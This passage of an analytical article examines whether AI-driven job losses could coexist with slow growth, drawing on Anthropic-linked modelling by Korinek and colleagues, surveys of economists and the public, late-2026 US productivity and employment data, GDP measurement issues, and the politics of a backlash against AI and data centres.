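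Every worker these occupations gain comes from a cognitive job. If 15% of cognitive workers moved, these occupations would have 25% more staff. If output per worker didn't rise, the average wage would have to fall by 36% for employers to want that many workers. In the paper's main results, the average wage rises slightly in every scenario, so a large movement of workers has to come with a large rise in output.

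The rise in output also depends on building much more capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI, which contributes more to GDP than the 13% rise in TFP does. With capital worth about 3.5 times GDP, the extra stock would cost about $66 trillion at 2025 prices. Building it in three and a half years would take roughly half of GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment.

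That sum is probably too high, because the model has a single kind of capital that wears out at 5% a year. Chips last only a few years and have to earn back their cost faster, so fewer dollars of chips would produce the same income. But even a third of the sum would be about a sixth of GDP each year, far above Citadel Securities' figure of 2% for AI investment in early 2026. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than Americans' past saving would supply. They defend this assumption by arguing that the world market finances computing capacity and that firms can build it in a year or two.

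### Can any setting give high unemployment with little growth?

If cognitive pay falls more slowly, more people lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues ran the extreme scenario with four different speeds.

| How much of the gap cognitive pay closes each year | All of it, at once | Half (main case) | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
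| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | −42% | −12% | −3% | +3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +37% | +32% | +31% | +29% |
| Output per employed worker, compared with no AI | +36% | +45% | +46% | +47% |

From one end of the table to the other, unemployment rises by 12 percentage points and GDP is 7 points lower, but output per worker is higher. Job loss reduces the country's gains from AI but does not make growth slow.

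Scarcer capital reduces growth more. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental cost, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above its no-AI path instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% below its own no-AI path. GDP would still grow by about 7% a year from mid-2026.

A footnote in the paper describes the case closest to the popular forecast. AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers 90% of the time and creates no new tasks. Displaced workers face the poor job prospects of the extreme scenario, and capital is scarce. GDP is 7.2% above the no-AI path, while workers' total income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the country's gain.

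Korinek and colleagues don't report unemployment for this case. If the same proportion of displaced workers stayed jobless as in the extreme scenario, the unemployment rate would be between 6% and 7%. Many workers would think the economy was doing badly, even though GDP would be growing by nearly 4% a year.

Growth could be lower still if AI saved firms very little, but automation would then soon make capital too expensive for firms to continue. With a saving of 5% and the paper's main assumption about capital, its equations imply that firms stop automating after machines have taken over about 5% of people's work and output per worker has risen by about 4%.

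The remaining possibility is a collapse in demand, which can't happen in the model because total spending always keeps up with what the economy can produce. Suppose a slump cut GDP by 8% in the substantial scenario and employers cut jobs in proportion. GDP in 2030 would be about the same as without AI, and unemployment would be about 12%. This would look like mass job loss with ordinary economic growth, but output per worker would still be 9% higher than without AI. To cancel the GDP gain in the extreme scenario, a slump would have to cut GDP by a quarter, close to the scale of the Great Depression.

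### What else the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their projections stop at 2030. Capable robots would probably raise growth further, but they would also threaten the jobs that displaced cognitive workers move into.

The model assumes that displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn as much as everyone else in their new occupation. In reality, people who lose a long-held job often earn less for years, so the model understates the harm to these workers. The assumption has less effect on GDP, which would be less than 2% lower if the people who changed occupation in the extreme scenario produced half as much as the model assumes.

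The model also leaves out improvements in machines on tasks automated before 2024, which Jones and Tonetti consider the main source of past growth. Including these improvements would make growth faster.

There is no politics in the model either. Governments don't tax AI, restrict it or protect jobs, however high unemployment rises.

Economists who reviewed a draft raised other objections that Anthropic lists as unresolved. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all, since cheaper services might attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understates effects that are already visible. More than one thought that AI could speed up technological progress much more than the model allows. New demand for cheaper services would make mass job loss less likely, and faster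 progress would make a boom more likely, so both objections count against the forecast that combines job loss with slow growth.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

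The median respondent expects that by 2030 AI will manage six of the eight tasks and people will use it for 40% of what it can do. AI would cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third and replace the worker in about half of cases. Finding a job in a new occupation would take about eight months, compared with three for a normal job search.

Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median results are close to those of the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment at 4.6%. Most Americans expect AI to cut jobs, but with their assumptions about AI, the model typically projects a rise in unemployment of less than one percentage point.

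This is weak evidence about what the public thinks will happen to the economy, because nobody in the survey forecast growth or unemployment. The link between the two comes from the model. The results also depend on the list of tasks. Based on that list, the median cognitive worker expects AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median of 27%. Using 27% would put AI's reach below that of the modest scenario.

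### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI capability in 2030 to 69 economists, who gave a forecast for each. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before the Anthropic paper appeared.

| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, a year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
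| Labour share | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | 8% | 13% | 24% |

In the economists' forecasts, too, job loss and productivity growth rise together, although the economists did not use a shared model that would require this. With rapid progress, they expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall by about 3.5 percentage points by 2030. They expect both changes to be small compared with those in the extreme scenario. They forecast GDP growth averaging 3.3% a year between 2025 and 2029 with rapid progress, while the extreme scenario has GDP growing by nearly 10% a year from mid-2026.

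This gap comes mostly from the effects of AI use rather than from how widely people use it. The economists' figure for AI use, 24% of work hours, is not far below the 30% of work that AI performs in the extreme scenario. But in that scenario AI more than doubles productivity on the work it does and usually replaces the person. The economists wrote that past technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips and an ageing population would hold growth back.

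The economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance and were much less sure what would happen in it. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about the long run mainly because they expect different effects from the same AI, rather than because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse. If Karger and colleagues are right, better evidence about AI's future capabilities would not settle the argument about growth.

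### How far apart are the forecasts?

The economists' main forecast was that GDP would grow 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. Karger and colleagues compared this with nine forecasts from government agencies, international organisations and private firms. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%.

Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth vary far more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates from 14 publications, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to about 30. The selection below also describes how each publication treats jobs.

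| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | What happens to work |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | Slower job growth in the most exposed occupations so far |
| European Central Bank, 2025 (euro area) | 0.29 | Most firms don't plan to cut staff |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI replaces 7% of US workers |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Everyone stays employed, but wages fall by about 85% |
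| Epoch AI, 2025 (world) | 30 | Not discussed |

The last two assume that AI will do nearly all human work within about 20 years. Epoch AI's model gives growth of 12% to more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% to 40% of tasks, similar to the extreme scenario. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread to three questions: whether AI will learn the hard, context-dependent tasks, whether regulation and company habits will delay its use, and whether it can automate research. Answers that lower growth also tend to lower displacement, at least before 2030. AI replaces fewer people if it can't do the hard tasks or if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it. Research is the exception, since AI could replace many office workers without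 speeding up discovery. But the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from faster research.

None of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection combines mass unemployment with slow growth. This is limited reassurance, because several don't cover employment, and those that predict the fastest growth either leave out unemployment or assume that everyone still has a job.

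## What do the job and productivity figures up to late 2026 show?

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 8 December. Over the full year it grew by 2.4%, close to its long-run average.

| Growth, % a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Since a year earlier | Since late 2019 |
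|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, business outside farming | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Output | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Hours worked | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour, manufacturing | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Manufacturing output per hour has grown by an average of 2.0% a year since 1987, but it has hardly risen since 2007. The recent productivity gains therefore come from the rest of the economy.

Workers received 52.7% of the value of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Scheid reported 54.1% for mid-2026, but the Bureau revises these figures, so the drop may not all have happened in one quarter. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year. If pay and output were adjusted with the same price index, the wage formula would imply that the labour share fell by about 0.9 points a year. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose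 by 18.7%.

### How noisy the figures are

An annual rate of 4.9% means that output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. Converting to a yearly rate multiplies any error in the quarterly figure by about four. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the quarter's rate at 3.6%, and a month later it raised its estimate of output growth by 1.2 percentage points. The year-on-year figure also rose, from 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

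The three quarters before that averaged only about 1.6% a year. The economist Dean Baker, in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, put the average at 1.1%, based partly on an assumed figure. He took this as a sign that the AI boom had not arrived, though one quarter later the same series could have supported the opposite conclusion.

Suppose quarterly growth rates typically differ from the underlying trend by 2.5 points in either direction, and these errors are independent. The average of four quarters would then typically be off by about 1.25 points, and the average of sixteen by about 0.6. So even four years of data would only just distinguish 2.2% growth from 3%.

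### Is AI behind the rise since 2022?

Output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group. The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause, because growth sped up when AI investment was still tiny, during a burst of job changes and new businesses after the pandemic. AI could still have become the main cause later.

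The offices where AI is most useful do show the expected pattern. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries (information, finance and insurance, and professional and business services), which produce over 40% of US GDP, have cut jobs while producing more since late 2022. But it lists AI as only one cause, along with companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

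Syverson compared the share of firms using AI in each sector of the economy with the change in that sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Contributions tended to improve more in sectors that used more AI, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because its contribution rose sharply even though it used little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, but dropping the sector that fits worst usually strengthens a correlation.

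CSIS makes the strongest case against AI as the cause of the recent pickup in productivity growth. It finds that output has grown at almost the same pace since 2022 as it did between 2013 and 2019, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 points a year. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year. The newest figures still fit the CSIS description, since output grew by only 2.6% over the past year and hours barely grew.

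CSIS accepts that automation could produce the same pattern, and offers three further pieces of evidence:

- Capital grew more slowly too, which is odd if firms were installing machines to replace people.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates TFP after removing the effect of working people and equipment harder. This measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.
- None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicts which industries cut back on hours after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth. One of the six uses data from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

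The number of surplus workers an industry kept in 2020 and 2021 does predict the cuts. Suppose a firm needs 100 people but kept 104 in case demand recovered. If it lets the extra four go over four years, its output per worker rises by about 1% a year, and then the gains stop. If such cuts explain the national pickup, productivity growth should drift back towards 1.5%. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing over the next decade would then be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast.

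The San Francisco figure covers a single year, so it is subject to the same noise as the headline number. The industry comparison is more convincing, but its productivity data stop in 2024, and much of the growth in AI use came later.

Hours may also be growing slowly because few new workers are available. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics points to slow growth in the labour force as well as weak hiring. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), he credits the productivity gains to investment in equipment and research, and to people staying longer in their jobs and getting better at them. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo, by contrast, thinks the lack of job changes is holding productivity back, because fewer people move to jobs that suit them better.

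### Are people losing jobs to AI?

Across the whole workforce, there is little sign that AI has raised unemployment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Yale's Budget Lab reported in June that it found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

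In a US Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms say AI has affected their headcount, and as many report gains as losses. A Danish study linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that AI had changed which tasks people did but had not yet changed their employment, hours or pay.

Even so, some tasks are shifting to AI. One in five US workers say AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor, according to a survey of 1,106 employed adults listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. That counts as automation even if the colleague is still employed.

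### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

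The gap was about 15% in July 2025 and comes mostly from firms hiring fewer people, according to a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. The summary also lists the study's caveats. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The results also became more sensitive to the choice of model once the researchers allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% decline with such controls, concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

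Higher interest rates are a rival explanation for the fall in hiring in exposed occupations. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring started falling between those dates. With extra controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no notable decline for entry-level workers until 2024, when AI was much better and a direct effect is more plausible. Remote work may matter too, since it makes new recruits harder to train.

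Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They used the government's household survey to compare these graduates with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. A broader unemployment rate, which includes graduates who want a job but aren't searching, is nearly two percentage points higher, but it hadn't risen significantly either.

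The two results can both be right. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, partly supports this reading. Among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In the monthly ADP data on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), employment as home health aides, a job that AI barely touches, is growing faster among young workers than among older age groups.

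A large move into less productive jobs could keep productivity growth slow despite fast automation, but this one is still far too small to matter nationally. If young people in exposed occupations would normally be one in 30 US workers, a 19% shortfall is about 0.6% of US employment, built up over more than three years.

The gap may now be spreading beyond the young, though only slightly. According to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 1.1% in the least exposed in the year to July 2026. This one-point gap is about half the annual pace that would count as large-scale automation if it applied to all work, and exposed occupations are only part of the economy.

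### Call centres

Call centres are the closest thing to a whole industry under pressure from AI. Their worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, but have since stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

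A fall of 5.3% in two and a half years is about 2.2% a year, which would count as large-scale automation if it happened across the whole economy. The fall could be faster. In one study, an AI assistant helped customer support staff solve 15% more problems per hour. If every call centre had such a tool and the number of problems stayed the same, call centres would need 13% fewer staff hours.

Most people who leave don't move into better-paid work. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

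In the Philippines, however, call centres and related outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The Straits Times notes that such totals can't isolate the effect of AI, since hiring might have been stronger without it. Cheaper service could also win Philippine firms more contracts, taking work from call centres elsewhere. Revelio Labs found that the global decline began in high-income countries, which would be consistent with such a shift.

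### What the productivity figures miss

GDP counts what people buy at the prices they pay. If someone stops paying $300 for tax preparation, uses a free chatbot instead, and spends the $300 on a weekend away, GDP is unchanged, although the person now has both the tax return and the weekend. The problem also affects paid AI because its price falls so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a constant AI bill buys far more each year.

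GDP already includes the roughly $250 billion a year spent on AI computing but not the computing's growing efficiency, which Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure (Conversable Economist, *Is GDP failing to capture AI*, 2026). Adjusted for quality, US AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025 (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026). If people bought AI for its own sake, growth that fast in a product that makes up a little under 1% of GDP would add about 8 percentage points to a year's GDP growth under the US method of calculating it. But firms buy much of it to make other things, and a 20-fold increase in computation is worth only what it adds to those products, so the quality-adjusted figure is a poor guide to how much better off people are.

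A different error in measured productivity arises while firms reorganise. Suppose a firm has 100 people who each produce $100,000 a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%. Statisticians would have counted an office building as output if the five had built one, but they don't count the redesign. The next year all 100 return to their usual work and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than at the start. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because the measured figure dips before it rises.

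With earlier technologies, Syverson and two co-authors found that the dip could last well over a decade and lower productivity by more than 10% in total, or up to about one percentage point a year. A dip would also weaken the CSIS argument, because it would lower the San Francisco TFP figure. But the J-curve can explain almost any disappointing number, so it deserves little weight until the upswing arrives.

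A third gap comes from how GDP counts sales by Nvidia, the chip designer. US investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*), but most of that equipment is imported, and GDP subtracts imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that this leaves GDP too low. Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000, and an American data centre buys it inside a server for $50,000. GDP counts the $50,000 as investment and subtracts it as an import, for a total of zero. Nvidia's $30,000 should count as an export, but customs has no record of one because the chip went to the server maker without entering the US.

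Epoch AI estimates that this has taken about 0.3 points off US GDP growth over the past year. Business output is about three-quarters of GDP, so applying the whole correction to it would raise growth in output per hour from 2.4% to about 2.8%. But the extra output comes from designing chips and is unrelated to whether AI is replacing workers elsewhere.

### Which case do the figures fit?

These errors could hide a point or more of productivity growth a year, but not job losses, because payroll records count workers directly. Those records show no economy-wide displacement, so the late-2026 figures show ordinary productivity growth without mass automation. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of people's work at about 1.4% in mid-2026. Even if AI had freed all of those hours since late 2022, that would have added roughly 0.4 points a year to growth in output per hour, a little over half of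 the pickup since the 2010s.

The best description of the figures so far is little automation, with real damage to some groups of workers. They are equally consistent with the early stage of faster automation, because a technology that does 1.4% of the work would look much the same in national figures whether it went on to do 4% or 30%. The figures below would distinguish the three cases over the next few years.

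| Figure | Latest | Mass automation, slow growth | Little automation | Early stage of a boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs of experienced workers in exposed occupations, compared with others | No gap | Fall steadily | No gap | Start to fall |
| Growth in output per hour, averaged over four years | About 2.2% | Stays near 2% | Drifts towards 1.5% | Rises to 3% or more |
| TFP growth, adjusted for how hard people and machines work | 0.07% | Stays low | Stays low | Rises well above 1% |
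| Productivity gains in industries that use the most AI | No clear lead | No clear lead | No clear lead | Clear lead |
| Pay of people who leave exposed jobs | Somewhat lower | Much lower | Little change | Depends on where they go |

Employment among experienced workers is the most useful of these measures, because productivity growth of around 2% fits both of the slower cases. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 would show whether the CSIS result holds for the years when firms began to use AI widely.

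## Would a political backlash arrive together with fast productivity growth?

Politics has moved ahead of the job figures. Payroll records show no economy-wide displacement, yet in November 2026 US voters approved almost every ballot measure that restricted data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. One argument about the politics of AI implies that the real revolt is still to come, and that it would break out in a booming economy:

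1. Voters turn against AI in large numbers only after it has cost large numbers of people their jobs.
2. If machines replace many workers quickly and output holds up, output per hour rises quickly.
3. So a mass backlash would tend to arrive during a productivity boom.

The second premise is mostly arithmetic, because producing the same output in a fifth fewer hours raises output per hour by 25%. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, equates job loss from AI with rapid productivity growth, though he doubts either will happen on a large scale. The first premise and the step to the conclusion are less secure.

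### Does a backlash need mass job loss?

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, defended the first premise in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published by Free Systems in May 2026. He distinguishes anxiety, which was already widespread, from backlash, meaning concrete demands for punitive policies. AI was not yet among the 20 issues Americans cared about most. When Fox News asked people to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% mentioned it. Hall also collected three years of proposed state AI bills. Most dealt with child safety, schools, workplace surveillance or automated hiring, and none responded to mass displacement.

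Hall predicts that the backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. He calls the number arbitrary, but he chose it because recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the president's party's vote share by about one point, and a two-point loss would have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. These estimates come from periods when unemployment rose as GDP fell, so he warns that they may not apply to job loss in a growing economy.

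A backlash could come even if few people lose their jobs. Hall cites research in which economic downturns shifted far more votes than there were people directly affected, apparently because voters judge the economy partly by how their neighbours, relatives and friends are doing. If 2% of workers lost their jobs and each had ten close contacts who vote, up to a fifth of voters would know one of them. People may already think AI job losses are more common than they are. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August survey of young adults in which more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

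Events since May count against the premise, at least by Hall's definition of backlash. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that more than 500 US jurisdictions had banned or paused new data centres before the November midterm elections, and that voters then approved 40 of 41 measures restricting them. According to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026), 12 of the 34 winning candidates for governor support bans or moratoriums, and campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Bans are concrete, punitive policies, so they fit Hall's definition, and they came without a two-point rise in unemployment.

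Job loss was not the main complaint, however. Levy's *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (2026) describes conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists joining forces over water, pollution and farmland. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), a Democratic consultant says voters resented tax breaks for developers while their own electricity bills rose. In Hall's essay, the writer Matthew Yglesias attributes the opposition mostly to people not wanting large buildings near their homes. That explains a lot of the opposition: Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Gallup, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their own area. But ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that about two-thirds oppose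 new data centres anywhere in the country, so some of the hostility must be towards AI or the companies behind it.

It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as "AI boosters", but the average Republican in Congress also leaned towards building data centres. Without the same figure for the Republicans who kept their seats, we can't tell whether AI contributed to the defeats or the party just had a bad year. Voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

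Congress now has a radical proposal too, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In May, Hall saw no sign that Sanders would soon have a concrete and viable plan.

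Fear for jobs is only one source of support for such a bill. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen Americans, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones. It also cites a September poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC News poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 73% saw a high risk that it would hack secure computers.

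People worry less about their own jobs, but the share of US workers who fear that technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27% (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Abroad, too, more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them, according to a 37-country survey (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

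The first premise, that a backlash requires many people to lose their jobs, is too strong, because voters have already turned against AI data centers without mass job loss. It is more plausible that AI will decide national elections only after many people have lost their jobs to it. Even if that is true, a wave of restrictions could come years before any productivity boom.

### How large a boom would come with the trigger?

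If 2% of workers lose their jobs to AI, none of them finds another, and output stays on its usual path, output per hour ends up 2% higher. Spread over three years, that gain temporarily raises productivity growth from its long-run rate of 2.2% a year to 2.9%, just short of the 3% that counts as rapid.

In every row below, unemployment rises by two percentage points over three years. AI may displace many more people than that, because the rise includes only those who stay jobless.

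| Workers displaced by AI | What they do next | Total gain in output per hour | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All stay jobless | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 5% | Two in five stay jobless; the rest produce a quarter as much as before | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 5% | Two in five stay jobless; the rest produce as much as before | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | One in five stays jobless; the rest produce as much as before | 10.2% | 5.5% |

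The same rise in unemployment can come with nearly ordinary productivity growth or with a boom. The more easily displaced workers find good new jobs, the more automation it takes to raise unemployment by two points, and the faster productivity grows in the meantime. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output per worker already grows by about 4% a year while unemployment rises by less than one point. If they are right, the boom would be well under way before unemployment reached Hall's trigger.

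The link between a backlash and fast productivity growth is much tighter for the job losses that AI companies' leaders talk about. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of unemployment between 10% and 20% within five years. If unemployment rose from 4.3% to 15% in that time and output kept growing at its usual rate, output per hour would grow by about 4.6% a year.

But voters notice jobs, pay and prices rather than output per hour, so a rise in output per hour need not feel like a boom. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) predicts that any disruption from AI will show up in a recession, because almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during downturns. Output per hour could then rise while GDP fell, as in 2009, so a backlash could coincide with fast productivity growth in a shrinking economy. Voters would also have several things to blame, which would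 blur the clear story about AI that Hall considers necessary.

### Small losses that moved votes

Job losses can change elections without being large enough to show up in national productivity. Suppose 800 towns with 10,000 jobs each lose 2,000 of them to machines. One in twenty US workers then lives somewhere that has lost a fifth of its jobs. But the 1.6 million lost jobs are only 1% of the national total, so output per hour rises by about 1%. Spread over ten years, that gain is too small to distinguish from the normal variation in productivity growth.

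Chinese imports in the 2000s are the best-studied American case. A factory that closes because a foreign rival is cheaper leaves its town in much the same position as one that replaces its workers with robots. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They measured each area's exposure from its existing industries and the growth of Chinese imports in those industries, and used China's sales to other rich countries to filter out changes specific to the US. Each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by 0.6 percentage points. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, put the national loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, less than 2% of US employment.

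*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) covers elections from 2000 to 2016. Areas with more exposure to Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Mostly white counties moved towards conservative Republicans, while counties where minorities were in the majority moved towards liberal Democrats. The researchers call their evidence strong but not definitive.

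National productivity growth doesn't explain this shift. Output per hour grew quickly until 2005 and slowly afterwards, while the political effects of the import shock built up across both periods.

Industrial robots eliminated even fewer jobs, about 400,000 by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, and barely affected national productivity. Yet Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that areas more exposed to robots gave Donald Trump more support in 2016, after allowing for trade, immigration and the decline of manufacturing. They calculate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election.

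That calculation sounds more dramatic than it is, because almost any influence looks decisive in a contest this close. Trump won the three states by about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million, so he would have lost them all if four voters in every thousand had switched sides. In a note on the 2016 election, Autor and colleagues found that the same three states would have flipped if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Frey and colleagues also rely on correlations, which can't rule out that some other difference between the areas explains the result.

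A European study deals better with the fact that people who have already lost a factory job no longer appear as factory workers. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, covered 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure from the occupations that person would probably have had in the labour market before robots, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast robots were spreading in that country. Voters with more exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers controlled for cultural attitudes and globalisation.

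In these studies, displaced workers and their neighbours changed how they voted, but few of them demanded limits on robots. They turned to candidates who talked about trade and immigration. This undermines the argument, because it suggests that slow, local displacement can feed a backlash without a productivity boom, and that voters may not direct that backlash at the technology.

### Luddites and Engels' pause

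In England between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines they blamed for ruining their trades. In 1830, farm labourers across the south did the same to threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used farm advertisements from newspapers in 66 English and Welsh towns to work out where threshing machines were in use. Riots were much more likely in parishes with the machines.

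This was also the time of Engels' pause, when wages lagged behind output per worker. Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by 12%. A 46% rise over sixty years is 0.6% a year, about a quarter of the long-run US rate, so Britain had displacement, unrest and a falling labour share while productivity grew slowly. The period is therefore a poor precedent for AI causing mass disruption in a booming economy, though people often cite it as one.

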